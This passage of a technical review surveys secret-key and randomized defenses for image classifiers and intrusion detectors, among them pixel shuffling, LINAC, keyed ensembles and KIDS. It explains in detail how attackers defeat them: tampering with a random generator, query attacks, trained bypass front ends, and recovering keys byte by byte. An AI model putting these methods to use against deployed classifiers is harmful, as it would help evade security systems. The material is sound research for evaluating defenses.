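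Smoothing provides only a modest guarantee. Guesmi and Shafique report that a smoothed ImageNet classifier has a certified accuracy of 56 percent at a radius of 0.5 and 20 percent at a radius of 3. DRIFT scored 65.1 and 27.5 percent at the same distances, but only against the attacks its designers tried, while the certified figures cover every possible attack within the radius. Smoothing guarantees nothing outside the radius. Dahiya and colleagues cite Cohen's finding that the chance of an adversarial example existing was 17 percent at 1.5 times the certified radius and 53 percent at twice the radius.

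### Who supplies the random numbers?

Computers usually calculate random numbers from a starting value called a seed, and a generator given the same seed produces the same sequence. An attacker who learns the seed, or works out the generator's internal state from its output, can predict later draws. So in practice, fresh randomness depends on a small stored secret, and the defender has to protect the seed as carefully as any other key.

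Dahiya and colleagues studied an attacker who tampers with the generator itself. They attacked randomized smoothing that used PCG64, the default generator in NumPy, a widely used mathematics library. PCG64 produces 64 random bits at a time. To turn these into bell-curve noise, NumPy uses 8 bits to choose a slice of the curve, one bit for the sign, and the other 55 for the position within the slice. The researchers changed only the sign bit, making the noise always positive. The noisy copies then covered only a small part of the image's surroundings, and the vote was often more one-sided than it would have been with correct noise.

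They certified 500 CIFAR-10 images with this noise. Among the images that kept their original label, the certified radius more than doubled for 18 percent and was 81 times too large in the worst case. A milder version, which flipped the sign only some of the time, still inflated one radius 18-fold. A user who saw these larger certificates could mistake a fragile answer for a safe one. An attacker can also make the radius too small, which wastes the defender's computing time.

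The tampering hardly changed the classifier's accuracy, so measuring accuracy did not reveal it. The standard randomness tests from NIST, the US standards institute, also failed to detect it at their default settings. NIST designed these tests for cryptography, and the researchers want a version suited to machine learning.

This attacker needs access to the defender's software, hardware or cloud provider, which rules out most spammers. But Dahiya and colleagues recall a precedent, in which the US National Security Agency pressed to have a generator called Dual EC DRBG included in an official standard. Cryptographers had doubts about it by 2005, but the security company RSA still made it the default in its encryption library. Documents leaked in 2013 confirmed that the agency had a program to weaken encryption standards.

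## Can a secret shuffling of pixels stop an attacker?

Drawing a new random setting each time protects a classifier poorly, because the classifier has to work with nearly every setting. A defender can instead choose one random setting, keep it secret for the life of the model, and train the network to work with that setting alone. An attacker who guesses the wrong setting then gets a system that hardly works. This is much closer to a cipher, since the defender can publish the method and keep only the key secret.

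Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy, of the University of Geneva, based the defense in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) on Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography. They argued that no algorithm is secure unless it contains something the attacker doesn't know, and doubted that defenses against attackers who know everything would have much practical use.

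### Shuffling the whole picture

The defense by Taran and colleagues rearranges the pixels of every image in the same secret order before the image enters the network. The defender trains the network on images scrambled the same way, so it learns to recognize them. Taran and colleagues wanted the transformation to be independent of the training data, so that nobody could learn it from the data, and they wanted every classifier to have its own key. Each self-driving car, for example, would scramble its images in a different order. Their test images had 784 pixels, which allows 784! orders, equivalent to a key of about 6,400 bits.

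They tested the defense on handwritten digits and on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grayscale pictures of clothing. They used two attacks, the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step, and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that causes an error. They appear to have prepared the altered images on an ordinary classifier and then shown them to the keyed one. On the digits, the ordinary classifier misclassified almost all of the Carlini–Wagner images, while the keyed classifier misclassified only 9 to 15 percent of them. Under the single-step attack, the error rate was 92 percent for the ordinary classifier and 18 percent for the keyed one. On the clothing, the keyed classifier's error rate under the Carlini–Wagner attack was 12 to 13 percent, slightly above its 11.5 percent on unaltered pictures.

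These attackers had not adapted to the defense, and the smallest change that fools one classifier can easily fail on another. The threat model also allowed the attacker to submit images and see the results, but the researchers left such attacks for later work. They foresaw that an attacker might train a "bypass", a network that replaces the secret step. They thought this would require seeing the secret step's output, which a protected server or chip would hide.

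### Shuffling inside small blocks

Shuffling all the pixels in an image makes networks much less accurate on photographs. Image networks rely heavily on edges and textures, which are patterns among neighboring pixels, and shuffling separates those pixels. In a later comparison, networks trained on shuffled images had a clean accuracy of 65.16 percent on CIFAR-10 and 9.99 percent on ImageNet, while ordinary networks scored 95.45 and 73.70 percent.

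That comparison comes from two researchers at Tokyo Metropolitan University who found a way to keep most of the accuracy. AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), in *Encryption Inspired Adversarial Defense for Visual Classification*, shuffled pixels only within small blocks, so that the overall layout of the picture survives. The method works as follows:

1. Cut the image into square blocks, for example 4 by 4 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so a block contains 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 values.
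2. Use the key to generate one random order of the 48 positions.
3. Rearrange every block in that same order and put the blocks back in their places.
4. Train the network on images treated in this way, and treat every later image likewise before classifying it.

A longer paper, *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (AprilPyone and Kiya, 2020), added two variants. In bit flipping, the key selects half of the 48 positions, and the system replaces each value $v$ there with $255 - v$, as in a photographic negative. FFX encryption also uses the key to select half of the positions, but replaces the values there using a cipher for numbers. The cipher is, in effect, a fixed table that maps each of the 256 brightness levels to a number from 0 to 999.

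The number of possible keys for shuffling is

$$48! \approx 1.2 \times 10^{61} \approx 2^{203},$$

so a key is worth about 203 bits. For the other two variants, it is the number of ways to choose 24 positions out of 48, about 32 trillion or 45 bits.

The researchers tried four block sizes on CIFAR-10. For each, the table gives the key size (derived from their formulas), the clean accuracy, and the success rate of projected gradient descent (PGD) with a budget of 8/255 when the attacker had the weights but used a wrong key.

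| Block size | Shuffling: key bits | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD success (%) | Bit flipping: key bits | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 29 | 94.45 | 9.80 | 10 | 95.32 | 9.62 |
| 4 × 4 | 203 | 91.84 | 3.30 | 45 | 93.41 | 4.64 |
| 8 × 8 | 1,184 | 85.12 | 4.00 | 188 | 91.54 | 84.34 |
| 16 × 16 | 6,259 | 76.22 | 3.42 | 763 | 92.68 | 98.98 |

With shuffling, blocks larger than 4 by 4 greatly reduced accuracy without adding protection. With bit flipping, the protection collapsed as the number of keys grew. At the largest block size, the key had 763 bits, yet an attack with a wrong key worked 99 percent of the time, probably because the network applies the same small filters across the picture. If the pattern of flips is too large for a filter to cover, the network may learn features that survive any pattern, and then the key hardly matters. At the smallest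 block size, there are only 924 keys, so an attacker could try them all. AprilPyone and Kiya recommended blocks of 4 by 4.

### Which key did the attacker use?

At that size, none of the six attacks tried on CIFAR-10 succeeded against shuffling more than 5 percent of the time. One of them, SPSA, a query attack that estimates the gradient from changes in random directions, succeeded 3.00 percent of the time. Under PGD, the network with FFX encryption classified 91.48 percent of images correctly, compared with 46.44 percent for a network trained by a fast form of adversarial training. On ImageNet, every attack succeeded less than 7 percent of the time, and clean accuracy was within 2 percentage points of the undefended network's.

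The researchers also tried attacks designed to break the defense. Averaging gradients over 30 guessed keys succeeded 1.70 percent of the time against shuffling, and a transfer attack from a substitute model trained with the attacker's own key succeeded 5.07 percent of the time. Improving a guessed key step by step worked only against bit flipping.

These attackers had a severe handicap. In the threat model, the attacker "queries the protected model with their key", so the pixels of each query reached the network in the wrong order. The attacker optimized the image against the network's poor answers, and the researchers then tested the image under the right key. This was in effect a transfer attack from one key to another. The evaluation left out attackers who send images directly to the real system.

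Whether a real attacker would have this handicap depends on who applies the key. The paper describes two arrangements. In the first, meant for online image recognition services, users supply the key with each image, and an outsider without it gets useless answers. But every legitimate user then has the key and could leak it or use it to attack the system. In the second, meant for products such as self-driving cars, the system stores the key and applies it to every image it receives. An attacker can submit an ordinary image and receive the answer the network gives under the right key.

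AprilPyone and Kiya (2020) tested the second arrangement in *Ensemble of Models Trained by Key-Based Transformed Images for Adversarially Robust Defense*. They again used SPSA, along with two other query attacks, NATTACK and Square Attack. NATTACK searches for a distribution of adversarial images around the original, while Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that help the attack. The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10 in percent, with the earlier results for comparison.

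| Target | SPSA | NATTACK | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block shuffling, attacker's own key | 3.00 | 0.20 | not tested |
| Block shuffling, live system with the real key | 99.71 | 99.90 | 98.86 |
| Whole-image shuffling, live system with the real key | 99.70 | 99.40 | 98.80 |
| No defense | 100.00 | 99.64 | 99.19 |
| Fast adversarial training | 33.47 | 40.06 | 33.50 |

The attacks were no stronger in the second paper than in the first. SPSA ran with the same settings, and NATTACK ran for only 100 rounds instead of 500. The difference was the key the system used to answer. With the real key, both kinds of shuffling gave practically no protection, while adversarial training, which uses no secret, stopped most of the attacks.

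A query attack needs no key because the system applies the key to every image it receives. Let $S_k$ be the shuffling with key $k$ and $f$ the network. The attacker sends an image $x$, receives $f(S_k(x))$, and can test whether brightening a pixel helps the attack without knowing where the shuffling moves that pixel.

Shuffling also leaves the size of the attacker's change intact, because it moves values without altering them. If the attacker adds a change $\delta$ to the image, the network receives the shuffled image plus the shuffled change, and the largest entry of the shuffled change is the same as before. It follows that

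$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f(S_k(x+\delta)),\,y\big) \;=\; \max_{\|\delta'\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f(S_k(x)+\delta'),\,y\big),$$

where $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any value. The right-hand side describes an ordinary attack on the network, carried out directly on the scrambled picture. For every harmful change that exists there, a harmful change of exactly the same size exists for the original picture. The defense therefore removes no adversarial examples. It can only make them harder to find, and nothing in the training makes the network itself robust.

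The same reasoning applies to bit flipping, which reverses the sign of some changes. FFX encryption differs because it can turn a change of one brightness step into a large jump, but the attacker could leave the encrypted positions alone and alter only the other half. The later paper tested only shuffling against live queries.

Newer networks have the same weakness. Iijima, Shiota and Kiya (2024), in *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformers for Adversarially Robust Defense*, shuffled blocks of each image before passing it to a vision transformer, a network that itself cuts images into patches. The defended model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 97.69 percent on clean images and 93.78 percent against a refined version of PGD without the key. Square Attack reduced it to 0.43 percent, compared with 0.85 percent for the undefended transformer. Both this paper and the earlier one on query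 attacks therefore propose combining several keyed models.

### Making the classifier work without the key

A defender might try to stop query attacks by limiting the number of queries, but the key would still have to protect against an attacker who has stolen the weights and works offline. AprilPyone and Kiya expected it to, because they believed the key "cannot be extracted from the training data nor the model". They also argued that Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), an attack that treats preprocessing as if it changed nothing, would fail because a shuffled picture doesn't resemble the original.

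This is a fair objection to BPDA in its simplest form, which also requires the attacker to run the real preprocessing. But an attacker can learn a replacement for the secret step, much as Taran and colleagues had feared. Rusu and colleagues, at DeepMind, introduced a method for this in 2022 called Parametric Bypass Approximation (PBA). Write $f_\theta$ for the defended classifier with its stolen weights $\theta$, and $h_\psi$ for a small new network with adjustable numbers $\psi$. The attacker looks for

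$$\psi^* = \arg\min_{\psi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(h_\psi(x)),\,y\big)\Big],$$

the front end that makes the classifier as accurate as possible on ordinary, unshuffled pictures. The attack goes as follows:

1. Freeze the stolen classifier, so that its weights can't change.
2. Put the small front end where the secret shuffling would be.
3. Feed ordinary labeled training pictures through the pair. Whenever the classifier gets one wrong, adjust the front end to lower the loss.
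4. When the pair classifies well, run PGD through both parts, and send the altered images to the real system.

This training keeps the classifier fixed and adjusts the images to suit it, the reverse of normal training. The attacker doesn't need the output of the secret step or any queries to the live system, because the labels are enough to check whether the front end works.

For block shuffling, Rusu and colleagues needed only a very simple front end, a single linear layer in which each output value is a weighted sum of the input values in the same block. A block of 48 values takes 48 × 48 = 2,304 weights. Such a layer can represent the correct shuffling with a single weight of 1 in each row and column and zeros everywhere else. The researchers started from a layer that leaves the image unchanged and trained it for 300 passes through the CIFAR-10 training pictures. Each training step adjusts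 all the weights together, so the attacker doesn't have to try the 48! orders one by one.

They tried this on their own copy of the defense, which used 4-by-4 blocks and a much larger network with a clean accuracy of about 97 percent. PBA reduced its robust accuracy to 0 percent, both at a budget of 8/255 and when the budget instead limited the total size of the change (the root of the summed squares) to 0.5. It is unclear from their description whether the copy shuffled all 48 values separately or kept each pixel's three colors together, which would leave only 16! orders, or about 44 bits. This makes little difference to the attack, since one linear layer can express either kind of shuffling.

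The DeepMind researchers also found that an attacker can do considerable damage without the weights, the key or any queries. Images prepared on an undefended classifier lowered block shuffling's robust accuracy to 60.65 percent, and those prepared on an adversarially trained classifier lowered it to 21.17 percent. The original transfer test had used a substitute with the same defense and a different key, which was evidently a poor choice, though it seems a natural one. When the budget limited the total size of the change, transfer attacks still left 69 percent robust accuracy, so only PBA broke the defense completely under both budgets.

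PBA needs the model's weights, which AprilPyone and Kiya allowed the attacker to have. Taran and colleagues didn't allow this, so PBA can't be used against their version as specified. But they did let the attacker see the system's answers, and query attacks need only those answers to defeat whole-image shuffling.

The 203-bit key protected a function that an attacker could already recover from the weights. A cipher's design is the same whatever the key, so an enemy who learns the design learns nothing about the key in use. But the defender trains a keyed classifier's weights to fit one particular shuffling, so an attacker who has the weights and labeled pictures has enough information to build a working substitute for the secret step. For the key to protect anything, the defender has to keep the weights secret too, even though they are poorly suited to serve as a key.

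### Larger secrets and a key for every device

In *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings* (2023), AprilPyone, now publishing as MaungMaung, and coauthors Echizen and Kiya acknowledge that carefully designed attacks can bypass the earlier defense. Their new version retrains only the first and last layers of a public ImageNet-trained network on shuffled pictures. The weights of those two layers are now secret along with the key, which adds about 880,000 numbers to the secret, judging by the network's dimensions.

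At a budget of 4/255, this version correctly classified 64.74 percent of the images that the attacker prepared on the public network and 70.65 percent of those prepared on a copy retrained with a guessed key. Its clean accuracy was 71.98 percent, about 8 points below that of the public network. MaungMaung and colleagues did not test query attacks on the live system with the real key, which is where the earlier version had failed. Rusu and colleagues responded to the weakness by designing a more complicated keyed transformation called LINAC.

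The Geneva researchers' idea of giving each classifier its own key leads to a more modest goal, which is to limit the damage when one key is stolen. Suppose that every phone contains an image classifier, and someone extracts everything from one phone, including its key. An image that fools this phone will fool all the others if their classifiers are identical, but the damage might stay confined to one phone if each has a different key. MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya (2023) pursued this goal with block shuffling and vision transformers in *Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model*. The right test here is to prepare an attack on a model with one key and try it on models with other keys, because someone who had extracted the key from one phone could attack other people's phones this way.

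Keyed shuffling did well on this test. With blocks of 4 by 4 pixels, a fully retrained model had a clean accuracy of 83.40 percent on ImageNet. Its robust accuracy was 81.45 percent against adversarial images made using a model with a different key, at a perturbation budget of 4/255. But retraining took about 900 minutes on four A100 GPUs, or about 60 GPU-hours for a single key. Giving a million phones their own keys would take about 60 million GPU-hours.

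The researchers therefore also tried LoRA, a cheaper method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small number of additional ones, in this case 1.6 percent as many. It took about 20 processor-hours per key. Clean accuracy was only 2 to 3 points lower, but most of the protection between devices disappeared:

| Block size | Robust accuracy with full retraining (%) | Robust accuracy with LoRA (%) |
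|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 81.45 | 51.56 |
| 8 × 8 | 80.68 | 7.62 |
| 16 × 16 | 79.58 | 0.73 |

The number of possible keys is the same in both columns, and it is largest in the bottom row, where attacks prepared with a wrong key nearly always succeeded. MaungMaung and colleagues suspect that the first layer, trained with little computation, doesn't fully capture the keyed shuffling. If so, two models with different keys may still make much the same mistakes. The results for full retraining are also uncertain, because the attacker used only the public model and a copy with a guessed key as substitutes, and didn't try the adversarially trained models that had worked best in DeepMind's transfer attacks on block shuffling.

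## Do more complex keyed transformations and ensembles hold up better?

An attacker with the weights could imitate block shuffling's secret step, and one without them could query the live system. Researchers have tried to fix the first weakness with transformations that are harder to imitate, and the second by combining several keyed models.

### A small network fitted to every picture

Rusu and colleagues, who broke block shuffling with Parametric Bypass Approximation (PBA), proposed a replacement in the same paper. Their defense, Lossy Implicit Network Activation Coding (LINAC), uses the fact that a small neural network can store a picture. The network receives the position $p$ of a pixel and outputs a color $\Phi_\phi(p)$. Training adjusts its weights $\phi$ to bring this output close to the pixel's real color $x(p)$:

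$$\min_{\phi}\ \sum_{p}\big\|\Phi_\phi(p)-x(p)\big\|^2$$

LINAC trains a separate small network for every image that arrives:

1. Use the key, a secret 64-bit number, as the seed of a random number generator, and let the generator set the network's starting weights. These are the same for every image.
2. Train the network to reproduce the image. The generator also decides the order in which training uses the pixels. Stop after ten passes, when the network reproduces the picture only roughly.
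3. Feed each pixel's position to the trained network and read the 256 numbers in its middle layer. They replace the pixel's three color values.
4. Give the result to a large image classifier that the defender has trained on pictures encoded with the same key.

The defended classifier was 93.08 percent accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images, about 4 points below an ordinary classifier. Encoding an image took about as much computation as classifying it, so the defense roughly doubled the computation needed per image.

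Stopping early discards fine detail, and this loss seems to provide some of the protection. After five passes, the defense kept 49.01 percent robust accuracy under one transfer attack, but its clean accuracy fell to 85.74 percent. After 50 passes, robust accuracy under the same attack was 35.90 percent and clean accuracy was 95.87 percent.

### Attacking LINAC without its key

Rusu and colleagues gave the attacker the classifier's weights, the training data and every detail of the method except the key. They first tried guessing the key, drawing 100,000 at random and using each to encode 100 test images for the defended classifier. Its accuracy averaged about 30 percent, and the best key reached 57 percent. These keys did better than chance (10 percent), which a wrong key to a good cipher would not. But a fairly good guess doesn't bring the attacker closer to the right key, because neighboring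 seeds give unrelated starting weights. Trying all $2^{64}$ keys at a billion per second would take 585 years.

The key in the experiment would have been much easier to guess, because the researchers generated it by seeding another random number generator with 42, a popular choice among programmers. They also printed the key in the paper. Both are harmless in an experiment, but a company that generated its key from such a common seed would have almost no secret.

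The researchers then prepared adversarial images on other models and tested them on the defended classifier. They used four attack methods and counted an image as correctly classified only if all four failed. The second column of the table shows results for attacks that change each pixel value by at most 8/255. The third shows results for attacks whose total change (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes) is at most 0.5.

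| Where the attacker prepared the images | Robust accuracy, per-pixel budget (%) | Robust accuracy, total budget (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended classifier | 81.91 | 86.06 |
| Ten LINAC classifiers with guessed keys | 75.64 | 83.48 |
| Classifier adversarially trained for the per-pixel budget | 54.97 | 79.42 |
| Ten modified LINAC classifiers with guessed keys | 51.17 | 71.89 |
| Classifier adversarially trained for the total budget | 39.20 | 71.92 |
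| All 23 of these models | 37.04 | 68.41 |
| Defended classifier with a PBA front end | 35.32 | 61.23 |

The modified LINAC classifiers used the small network's last layer instead of its middle one. The last layer outputs a rough copy of the original image, so the attacker could use the simplest form of BPDA, which treats the encoding as if it changed nothing.

For PBA, the researchers trained a single layer of 7,168 adjustable numbers to imitate the secret encoding. With this front end, the stolen classifier was 95.35 percent accurate on ordinary pictures, better than with the real key. Projected gradient descent (PGD) reduced the combination's accuracy to zero, so the classifier had no robustness of its own. The altered images often failed on the real system only because the front end imitated the encoding imperfectly. A linear layer can reproduce block shuffling exactly, but no layer that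 simple can reproduce a training run. A larger front end might come closer.

The last two rows of the table are separate results. Some images that survived all 23 models may have been vulnerable to PBA, so an attacker who used both would reduce robust accuracy to at most 35.32 percent, and probably lower. However, this attacker would need several attempts per image. The best single attack in either row left robust accuracy at about 44 percent.

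Rusu and colleagues present LINAC as a way to hinder attacks, "without making any claims of robustness". For comparison, Iijima and colleagues list an adversarially trained classifier with a clean accuracy of 93.27 percent and, at the same per-pixel budget, a robust accuracy of 71.07 percent against attackers who know everything about it. A defender who can train such a classifier has little reason to choose LINAC against this type of attack.

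The threat model also excludes the attack that had defeated block shuffling most easily. It assumes that an attacker without the key can't query the defended classifier with images of their choice, although any user of a live system can. The researchers did test Square Attack, which needs only a model's outputs, but they ran it on the substitute models and the PBA version, so its success rate against LINAC with the real key is unknown.

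### Does fitting a network hide the gradients?

A later experiment on a related design without a key gives some reason to worry about such queries. *Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers* (Shor, Fetaya and colleagues, 2025) also fitted a small network to each image, but its classifier used some of the network's fitted parameters as input instead of its activations. The attacker knew the whole system and could compute gradients through the fitting process.

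On Fashion-MNIST, the classifier's clean accuracy was 89.1 percent. With a large perturbation budget of 32/256, an attack that followed the gradient through every fitting step reduced accuracy to 48 percent. Splitting the process into shorter segments reduced it to 34.1 percent, because gradients tend to fade over many steps. AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that includes Square Attack, reduced it to 5 percent. At 8/256, however, AutoAttack and the best gradient attack both reduced it to about 64 percent.

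Shor and colleagues attribute much of the apparent robustness to gradient masking. They also suggest that fitting removes part of the attacker's change, because a small network learns a picture's broad structure before its fine detail. Their experiments used simple grayscale pictures and a different encoding, so the figures don't apply to LINAC. But the experiments show that a fitting step can defeat gradient attacks while leaving many adversarial examples that other methods can find.

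### Nine classifiers with nine keys

The Geneva researchers who had introduced whole-image shuffling tried to recover its lost accuracy by combining several classifiers, each with its own shuffling, but this helped only a little. In *Defending against adversarial attacks by randomized diversification* (Taran, Rezaeifar and colleagues, 2019), one keyed classifier misclassified 47 percent of unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 25 together misclassified 39 percent, compared with 21 percent for an undefended classifier.

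They therefore switched to a gentler transformation. It uses the discrete cosine transform, as JPEG compression does, to describe a picture as a sum of wave patterns, from broad to fine. The defender leaves the broad patterns unchanged and uses a key to choose which finer ones to invert. People can hardly see the difference. Each classifier learns from pictures altered with its own key, and the system adds up the classifiers' scores. The researchers call this key-based diversified aggregation. For a CIFAR-10 picture, each key consists of 256 yes-or-no choices, or 256 bits.

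In *Robustification of deep net classifiers by key based diversified aggregation with pre-filtering* (Taran, Rezaeifar and colleagues, 2019), nine classifiers together misclassified 19.4 percent of unaltered images, slightly fewer than an undefended classifier did. On images altered by a Carlini–Wagner attack to fool an undefended classifier, the nine had an error rate of 21 to 23 percent, while the undefended classifier misclassified all of them.

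A control experiment undercuts this result. *Machine learning through cryptographic glasses* (Taran, Rezaeifar and colleagues, 2020) tested the same kind of images on a second undefended classifier, which differed from the first only in its random starting weights. These images rarely fooled it either. The attack's minimal changes often fail on another model, whether or not that model uses a key.

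The researchers also attacked the live system with the OnePixel attack, which needs no gradients and changes only one, three or five pixels. With five pixels, it raised an undefended classifier's error rate from 10.7 to 79.02 percent. The nine keyed classifiers got 9.1 percent wrong, about the same as on unaltered images. But the defense also included a filter that replaces pixels that differ sharply from their neighbors, and this attack creates such pixels, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the filter from that of the keys. A query attack that changes many pixels slightly would have been a better test, since the filter would probably let such changes through.

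Taran and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot see inside the system. They concede that an attacker who could might discover the keys or train a bypass. The assumption makes the threat model consistent, but the defender has to keep the weights and internal calculations secret as well as the keys.

### A vote behind a decoy

AprilPyone and Kiya designed their ensemble to stop the query attacks that had broken block shuffling. It has nine classifiers, each trained on images shuffled with a different key, and their majority vote decides the label. The probabilities it reports come only from the front-end model, which uses blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, while the other eight use blocks of 2 by 2.

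The ensemble had a clean accuracy of 95.56 percent on CIFAR-10, about the same as an undefended classifier. The table gives the success rates, in percent, of three query attacks with a perturbation budget of 8/255. All three succeeded more than 98 percent of the time against a single classifier with block shuffling.

| Target | SPSA | NATTACK | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine classifiers, all with 2 × 2 blocks | 58.33 | 9.21 | 11.32 |
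| Nine classifiers, all with 4 × 4 blocks | 34.29 | 8.98 | 10.38 |
| Front end with 16 × 16 blocks, eight others with 2 × 2 | 8.90 | 1.73 | 0.82 |

All three attacks use the reported probabilities to decide which changes to keep. Here the probabilities lead them toward images that fool the front-end model, which has only one vote in nine. The front-end model acts as a decoy, and the protection is greatest when it differs most from the others. Adding more classifiers made little difference. Accuracy under Square Attack was 90.59 percent with three classifiers and 93.56 percent with nine.

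An attacker who knows the design can ignore the probabilities and use only the voted label, as the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump do. AprilPyone and Kiya report no such attack, although it is the obvious adaptive attack on this defense. Label-only attacks usually need more queries, so the ensemble might still slow an attacker down, but we can't tell how much from the low success rates in the table.

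The decoy also makes the probabilities less useful to honest users. In the earlier experiments, a single classifier with 16-by-16 blocks was 76.22 percent accurate. For roughly one image in five, the system would therefore return the correct label alongside probabilities that favor another class. Such disagreements would also reveal the decoy to an attacker who hadn't read the paper.

Stolen weights would be a more serious problem. A 2-by-2 block contains 12 values, which can be ordered in about 479 million ways. An attacker with the weights could try every order, or train a PBA front end with only 144 weights for each model. Eight of the nine classifiers use blocks of this size, so an attacker who fooled those eight would win the vote without attacking the front-end model.

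### Choosing among keyed models at random

Iijima and colleagues combined keyed shuffling with fresh randomness. They trained four vision transformers, each on images shuffled with a different key. For each query, the system randomly picks three or all four models and averages their scores. The researchers compared this random ensemble with one that always averages all four. The table gives accuracy in percent, with perturbations limited to 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

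| System | Unaltered images | Gradient attack without the keys | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, always all four | 98.27 | 98.24 | 1.54 |
| CIFAR-10, random choice | 98.20 | 98.22 | 76.50 |
| ImageNet, always all four | 79.82 | 79.83 | 7.37 |
| ImageNet, random choice | 79.75 | 79.76 | 67.01 |

The four keys gave almost no protection against Square Attack until the system also chose a random set of models to answer each query. Because the set can differ between queries, an attacker can't easily tell whether the scores moved because of the latest change to the input or because of the new set.

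This protection rests on a very small secret. Four models allow only five choices: all of them, or one of the four sets of three. If an attacker submits the same image repeatedly, the system can return only five different sets of scores. If it is equally likely to use three or four models, the attacker will see all five after about 17 submissions on average. Write $a$ for the average over all four models and $b_i$ for the average without model $i$. The attacker can recognize $a$ because it is the mean of the other four answers, and can then calculate the scores $m_i$ of each model:

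$$m_i = 4a - 3b_i$$

An attacker who knows $a$ can run Square Attack as if the system always used all four models, and the attack reduced that system's accuracy to 1.54 percent. The random choice would then only multiply the number of queries by about 17. This calculation needs precise scores, and a system that returned only labels would reveal much less. Iijima and colleagues ran the standard Square Attack, which doesn't combine repeated answers in this way. Adding a fifth model raised accuracy under that attack to 80.08 percent but only increased the number of possible choices from 5 to 16.

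The four-model ensemble scored 76.29 percent on CIFAR-10 under the full AutoAttack. Iijima and colleagues compare this with the best entries on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers. The highest score they list is 71.07 percent, from the adversarially trained classifier mentioned above. The attackers in that ranking knew everything about their targets, whereas the gradient attacks in AutoAttack were run without the ensemble's keys. MaungMaung and colleagues made a similar comparison for their own keyed models and acknowledge that it is unfair for this reason.

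The results for LINAC and all these ensembles come from their designers, as did the good early results for block shuffling.

### How many keys can leak?

A system with several keys might still resist attacks after one key leaks. Iijima and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by giving some of a system's four keys to an attacker who used a refined version of PGD.

| Keys known to the attacker | Accuracy under attack (%) |
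|---|---|
| 0 | 98.22 |
| 1 | 95.65 |
| 2 | 27.86 |
| 4 | 0.26 |

An attacker with one leaked key did little damage, but two keys were enough to fool the ensemble on most images. The system averages scores instead of counting votes, so two models that are very confident in a wrong answer can probably outweigh the others. With all four keys, the attack almost always succeeded, so the models themselves were no more robust than ordinary ones.

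Tolerating one leaked key helps only if keys leak one at a time. An attacker who breaks into a server holding all four keys will probably get all of them. To benefit, the defender would have to run the models on separate machines, each with its own key, and replace a leaked key before a second one leaks. Each replacement requires retraining one of the four transformers.

An attacker may not need leaked keys. In 2022, PBA broke block shuffling with the weights and no key, yet Iijima and colleagues wrote in 2024 that attacks on keyed defenses, other than query attacks, fail unless the keys leak. An attacker who steals the weights of all four transformers could train a front end for each. If these front ends worked as well as they did against a single shuffled classifier, the result would resemble the bottom row of the table.

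## Can an attacker recover the key by querying the system?

The attacks on shuffled pixels worked without revealing the key. With some other defenses, an attacker can work out the key by querying the system. This is why Carlini and colleagues required in their 2019 guideline that queries reveal nothing about a secret. A recovered key is more useful to an attacker than one successful adversarial image, because the attacker can use it to prepare any number of attacks offline.

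### An intrusion detector that splits words in secret places

An anomaly detector learns what normal network traffic looks like and raises an alarm when traffic differs from it. An attacker who knows how the detector builds its model can disguise an attack as normal traffic. Mrdovic and Perunicic (2008) proposed applying Kerckhoffs's principle by giving each installation its own secret key. Each installation would then classify traffic a little differently, and an attacker without the key wouldn't know what traffic a particular installation classifies as normal.

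In 2010 Mrdovic and Drazenovic introduced a detector of this kind called the Keyed Intrusion Detection System (KIDS). It splits each message into words and learns which words are normal. The key decides which byte values count as breaks between words. If the breaks are the slash and the period, KIDS splits the web request "GET /index.html?id=7" into "GET", "index" and "html?id=7". If they are the letter e and the equals sign, it splits the same request into "GET /ind", "x.html?id" and "7". An attacker who pads a malicious request with familiar words but guesses the breaks wrongly may produce words that KIDS has never encountered.

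Each of the 256 possible byte values may or may not be a break, which allows up to $2^{256}$ keys, as many as a strong modern cipher has. Yet Juan Tapiador and colleagues showed in *Key-Recovery Attacks on KIDS, a Keyed Anomaly Detection System* (2015) that recovering the key is "extremely simple" for an attacker who can send requests and get feedback. Their attacks needed few queries, both when the attacker sees the anomaly score and when the attacker learns only whether KIDS classifies the request as normal.

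KIDS is vulnerable because an attacker can test each byte value separately. To find out whether the semicolon is a break, an attacker who knows that "index" passes as normal can send "index;index;index". If the semicolon is a break, KIDS splits the request into three copies of a familiar word. If not, it treats the request as one long unfamiliar word and will probably flag it as anomalous. One such query for each of the 256 byte values would recover the whole key.

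The attacker needs to know whether the detector flagged each probe. Intrusion detectors usually send alarms to the network's operator, not the attacker, and a series of failed probes would itself look suspicious. But if the detector blocks anomalous requests, the attacker can tell the result from whether the web server replies.

### A trigger planted by the defender

AI-Guardian, which Hong Zhu, Shengzhi Zhang and Kai Chen presented at a leading security conference in 2023, hides its key inside an image classifier. It uses a backdoor, a behavior trained into a network so that a particular pattern in the input, called the trigger, produces a planned answer. Backdoors are normally a form of attack, but here the defender plants one and keeps the trigger secret.

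The secret has three parts. A mask $M$ marks each pixel with 1 if the system keeps it and 0 if it replaces it. A pattern $Z$ supplies the replacement values. A permutation $P$ assigns each label another label as a code, so that 3 might become 7. The system stamps the pattern onto an image $x$ as follows:

$$t(x) = M\cdot x + (1-M)\cdot Z$$

The defender trains one network $f$ to do two things. It should give the correct label $y$ for an ordinary image and the code label $P[y]$ for a stamped one. To classify an image, the protected system stamps it, runs the network, and translates the answer back:

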